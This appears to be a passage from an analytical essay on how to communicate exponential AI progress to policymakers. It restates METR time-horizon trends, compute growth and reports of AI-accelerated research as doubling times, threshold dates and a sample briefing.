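Knowing a subject improves forecasts but doesn't make them reliable. Christandl and Fetchenhauer's economic experts did better than laypeople but still underestimated economic growth. AI researchers have made larger errors in their own field. In December 2024, over 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel did better in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. None of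 these answers is evidence of exponential growth bias, because a single proof is not a growing quantity and nobody knew what level of ability it would require.

How experts make a forecast also matters. In 2022, Steinhardt's impression was that AI researchers expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did. A year later, in formal forecasts with small rewards for accuracy, AI experts did better than superforecasters. Steinhardt suspects that researchers had put less effort into the earlier opinions, which he heard in hallway conversations.

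The wording of a question also influences experts' forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, notes that experts in such surveys gave substantially different dates when similar milestones were described differently. In the Swedish survey, people who rated their knowledge of AI higher tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. Only 25% of those invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in the subject.

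Nobody appears to have tested how accurately legislators, ministers or civil servants project exponential growth in AI. The closest evidence covers people who advise them. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%. These results give no sign that policy researchers' expectations differ much from everyone else's. They also cannot show whether policy researchers underestimate exponential growth, because someone who expects rapid AI progress may have good reasons to expect the economy to respond slowly.

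### Telling people about AI timelines

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date for powerful AI makes people more concerned. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, as UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different year for this: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no timeline. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

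The three groups together were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not support any of the policies more. Earlier dates generally had no greater effect than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, so a forecast of mass automation by 2026 allowed less than three years for it to happen. They did not test how credible people found each forecast, so this explanation is a guess.

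These null results differ from those of the Covid-19 experiments, in which people who received help with their estimates supported distancing more. In those experiments people worked out the growth for themselves, and the useful response was obvious. Menon and Zhang's participants read someone else's conclusion about a date, without figures they could use to check it. They may also have doubted that retraining or a basic income would solve the problem, so that an earlier date gave them no reason to support either.

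*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found experts just as hard to persuade. Participants, who had at least a year of relevant work experience or master's-level knowledge of machine learning, rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after reading a short text. None of the texts changed their beliefs significantly. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, on factual knowledge about AI and automation and beliefs about their economic effects. They investigated why AI has not yet polarised voters.

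No published experiment seems to have presented the same AI trend in different growth formats, such as a yearly percentage for one group and a doubling time for another. Menon and Zhang came closest by varying a date, but each date represented a different forecast, so their results cannot show whether people would understand an AI trend better in another format.

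## Restating AI trends in the tested formats

Explaining an AI trend clearly requires borrowing formats from the experiments on epidemics and savings. Converting a trend into these formats takes simple arithmetic, but the result is only as accurate as the growth rate used. Researchers disagree about how fast AI is improving and how long the current pace will last.

### The same growth in different forms

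In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is equivalent to growth of 150% a year, growth of 8% a month, or a doubling time of about 9 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 2.5).

A reader who knows that a quantity doubles every nine months can count four doublings in three years and arrive at 16-fold growth. Someone who reads "150% a year" and adds 150 percentage points each year gets only 5.5-fold growth. Giving the doubling time also prevents the common mistake of reading 2.5-fold growth as 250% growth.

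A doubling time needs dates, because it can change. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, doubling every 4.6 months. Anyone who assumed this pace would last two more years would have expected 36-fold growth, about six times what a rate of 2.5-fold a year produces. Readers also need to know what is doubling. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, counting all the chips sold to date, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling every 5.4 months. Growth was this fast largely because newer chips suit this work better, and Epoch AI expects it to slow. It can therefore be correct to say that AI computing power doubles every nine months or every five, depending on what is measured.

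### How METR fits its trend

Time horizons are harder to restate because they come out of a statistical model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

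p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of about that length. Of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

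METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons of systems that were the best of their time, log h = β₀ + β₁d, where h is the time horizon and d is the release date. The doubling time is ln 2 / β₁. A straight line through logarithms is an exponential curve, so METR assumes exponential growth and estimates its rate. METR checked this assumption on systems released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date.

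| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, since 2023, later fit | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7.1-fold (5 to 11) |
| WeirdML, June 2023 to February 2026 | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |

The first two figures come from METR's January update (METR, 2026), and the later fit comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar result on a different benchmark, using language models to estimate how long the tasks would take people. This is some evidence that the trend is not limited to METR's tasks.

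Estimates of AI time horizons are much less certain than estimates of how fast they grow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few tasks that long, and the system could already do most of the others. The ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is almost 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

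Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty about the time horizons but hardly affect their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every time horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to better contractors, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

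Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doublings of an AI system's time horizon do not all reflect equal gains in ability. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A system's time horizon could therefore rise from 2 to 30 minutes, almost four doublings, with little improvement in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

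Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that skills that matter for AI research are progressing fast but becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities still improve exponentially, but AI does worse when a task requires judgement. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Anyone who reports a doubling time for tasks that a computer can mark should therefore say that it covers only those tasks.

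### Dates and levels

Suppose two analysts agree on today's time horizon, but one expects it to double every four months and the other every seven, roughly METR's recent and long-run rates. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). The analysts can state their disagreement as a range of dates for reaching a given level, or as a range of levels on a given date.

| Forecast | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling | Ratio |
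|---|---|---|---|
| Months until a tenfold rise | 13 | 23 | 1.75 |
| Months until a thousandfold rise | 40 | 70 | 1.75 |
| Growth after 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold | 6 |
| Growth after 48 months | 4,096-fold | 116-fold | 35 |

Reaching a threshold takes a fixed number of doublings, so the projected times to reach it differ by the same ratio as the doubling times. The gap between the projected levels, however, keeps widening. A policymaker can plan for "between 13 and 23 months", but growth of "between 116 and 4,096 times" sounds as if the analysts know nothing.

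Dates are also safer for a reader who takes the midpoint of a range. The midpoint of 13 and 23 months is 18 months, which matches a doubling time of 5.5 months, the midpoint of four and seven. The midpoint of 11-fold and 64-fold is about 38-fold, but a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 21-fold.

However, a range of dates can make a forecast look more certain than it is. The same two analysts produce both the range of dates and the range of levels, and a hospital or ministry preparing for a particular day needs to know the level. A range of dates also leaves out the possibility that growth stops below the threshold. It should therefore include "or never", with a probability if the forecaster can give one.

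Long-range levels also make it easy for readers to mistake a ratio of task lengths for a ratio of ability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) restate a seven-month doubling time as AI becoming over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right, since 72 months contain a little more than ten doublings. But the thousandfold rise is in the length of the tasks, and nobody has a scale that could show one system to be 1,000 times as capable as another. The same trend could be stated as a date: "AI that can do one-hour tasks today will do tasks of six working months in just under six years." This is still a bold extrapolation, but readers can picture it and check it later.

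### Choosing a threshold that matters

A forecast of when a trend will reach the limit of a test is useful because the people who run the test can act on the date, whereas a tenfold rise has no significance in itself. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.4 doublings below that limit, or two to three months of growth. Writing long tasks and finding people to attempt them takes time, so testers can use such a forecast to decide when to begin.

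Human review has limits too. In an invented example, an office receives 100 pieces of AI-written code a week and can check 400. If the number it receives doubles every six months, the office reaches its limit in a year. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay that by six months, as would slowing the growth to a doubling every nine months. If new reviewers need five months of training, the office has to hire them within seven months unless it raises the limit another way.

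Some thresholds sound more meaningful than they are. A time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, refers to the time a person would need for the tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. A 40-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for a week, because METR compares AI with people who are new to the project, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

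### If the doubling time changes

A single doubling time hides any change in the speed of growth. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take 24.6 months instead of 30.

| Growth | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each takes 10% less | Each takes 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4-fold | 12 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
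| 8-fold | 18 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| 16-fold | 24 | 20.6 | 27.8 |
| 32-fold | 30 | 24.6 | 36.6 |

After two doublings, the three cases are only about a month apart, which would be too little to detect given the usual gaps between AI releases. By month 30, growth is 32-fold with a constant doubling time and about 96-fold with a shrinking one. If the doubling time never stopped shrinking, infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … adds up to 60. Nothing real can grow like that, so the shrinking must end at some point, and a forecast that uses it should include an end date.

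Growth in time horizons has sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's two estimates, 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023, also show faster growth. These figures are about as consistent with a single speed-up in 2023 or 2024 as with a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The later fit of 129 days shows no sign of a further change, but it averages over the whole period since 2023 and would be slow to show one.

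Readers can follow this without the formula. A table of when a quantity is due to double, with a column for each assumption, lets them see that the doublings get closer together and notice when one is late.

### If growth levels off

Ge and colleagues disagree with those who expect acceleration. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth is steepest, was on 6 June 2025. By this estimate, progress was already past its fastest stage.

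The S-curve fitted the data much more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their curve to minimise the error in minutes, whereas METR minimised the error in logarithms. Suppose a curve puts one system's time horizon at 10 minutes when it is really 1 minute, and another's at 170 minutes when it is really 150. The second squared error is larger in minutes (400 against 81), but the first is more than 300 times as large in logarithms. The error in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems, while the error in logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5.

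Later results count against the S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but growth clearly did not stop where this curve implied.

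Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. As one technology levels off, the next takes over, so their product can look exponential for years, but only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and they present the model to show how fragile the extrapolation is, not as a forecast.

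METR does not reply to the paper by name, but it objects to S-curves in general, arguing that time horizons have shown no sign of slowing and that the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. The objection is sound, but it also limits what can be inferred from METR's own curve. In the following example, a time horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles about every four months.

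| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 32 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 | 57 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 804 | 63 |

After a year, the lowest curve is 10% below the exponential, a gap far too small to detect when a confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. After two years it is 50% below. The curve reaches 40 hours after 21 months without a ceiling, after 27 months with a ceiling of 64 hours, and never with a ceiling of 32 hours. The shape of the curve therefore affects the dates of nearby thresholds much less than those of distant ones, unless the ceiling is close.

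### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest reason to expect shorter doubling times is that AI now helps to build its successors. After eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR staff estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks.

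METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important part of the argument.

The format "twice as fast" can itself mislead. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers could easily take this to mean that the systems are twice as good. If Anthropic's time horizons doubled every four months before the change and their growth has sped up in proportion, which METR does not claim, a speed-up of 1.9 would shorten the doubling time to 2.1 months. A tenfold rise would then take 7 months instead of 13. With the full range of 1.1 to 2.9, it would take between 5 and 12 months. Expressed as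 a level, the same range means that time horizons would grow between 10-fold and over 400-fold in a year.

The future pace depends partly on what caused the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

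In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast (the square of 2 to 3). Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's guess to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12. If better AI then speeds up researchers even more, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But by the same calculation, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace,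 which limits further acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training. Tadepalli uses an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast would take a 5.3-fold rise in labour alone, or a 2.5-fold rise in both labour and computing power. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, a shortage of chips could end the acceleration.

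OpenAI's figures come from ordinary work instead of benchmarks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is rapid progress, but a success rate, like a benchmark score, cannot keep doubling. The rise also doesn't correspond to a single change in time horizon, because in METR's equation it multiplies the horizon by 2.9 if β is 1 and by 8 if β is 0.5.

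Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at a success rate of 80%. The extrapolated figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at a doubling every four months, everyday research would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. The comparison is limited because the long time horizons were estimated from a general index of ability, not measured directly.

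In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. In an interview a month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

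These reports conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different companies and measure different things. Anthropic's models could be getting better at well-specified tasks twice as fast while OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon. But the reports do rule out a single doubling time for "AI progress". It is hard to tell when even a formal threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at AI doubling the pace of progress, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times includes that value. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.

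### Six weeks of delay

The Swiss students' answers about days gained suggest that time is also a good unit for describing what a precaution achieves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would delay dangerous AI by a median of 2 to 3 days, around 6% of the postponement, though many readers would assume the full six weeks.

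Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime, which probably explains much of the difference. The estimate comes from a model that relies on many uncertain assumptions, and "dangerous capabilities" is a vaguer threshold than a million infections. Still, a delay in days is far easier to judge than the equivalent change in level. At a four-month doubling time, a delay of 2 to 3 days leaves the time horizon between 1% and 2% lower on any given date, which would mean little to most people.

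A pause delays all later dates by the same amount, while a slowdown lengthens every remaining doubling, so it delays distant thresholds more than near ones. If a slowdown lengthened the doubling time from four months to five, a tenfold rise would come 3.3 months later and a thousandfold rise 10 months later.

### A sample briefing

The following text is for an office that checks AI-written software. Its starting level of 16 hours is invented, because METR's older test could not measure reliably beyond that point.

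> In January 2027, the leading AI system completes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer 16 hours. This office needs to know when that figure will reach 160 hours, or about a month's work, because an inspector who checks a result by redoing the task will then need a month to do it. If the length of the tasks doubles every four months, as it has recently, AI will reach a month's work in February 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the date is December 2028. If AI speeds up its own development and the length doubles every two months, the date is July 2027. Progress may also level off before AI reaches a month's work.

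| Length of task | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| 32 hours | March 2027 | May 2027 | August 2027 |
| 64 hours | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 128 hours | July 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| 160 hours | July 2027 | February 2028 | December 2028 |

> The starting figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would move these dates two to eight months earlier or later. If no system can do 32-hour tasks by August 2027, progress is slower than in any column of the table. A doubling that takes longer than the last one is an early hint of slowing, but the measurements are rough, so it is better to wait for a second late doubling before changing plans. Rules that lengthened the doubling time from four months to five would move the middle date from February to May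 2028.

The four- and seven-month columns are based on METR's measurements. The two-month column applies METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole field, which is a much weaker basis, so the briefing gives that date last. Experiments on other subjects support some parts of the text, but applying any of their findings to AI is an extrapolation.

| Part of the briefing | Tested elsewhere | Inference |
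|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | Reduced underestimation of an epidemic | Readers can weigh three of them at once |
| Date of reaching a threshold | Students estimated dates better than levels when growth was fast | Printing the date works as well as asking for it |
| Table of steps | Estimating in steps raised low estimates | Readers benefit from steps that somebody else has worked out |
| Range of dates, or never | People moved towards a forecast range that was accurate | They use a disputed range sensibly |
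| Sign of slowing | Not tested | Readers remember it and act on it |
| Months gained | Students judged days gained better than cases avoided | A rule can change AI's doubling time by a known amount |
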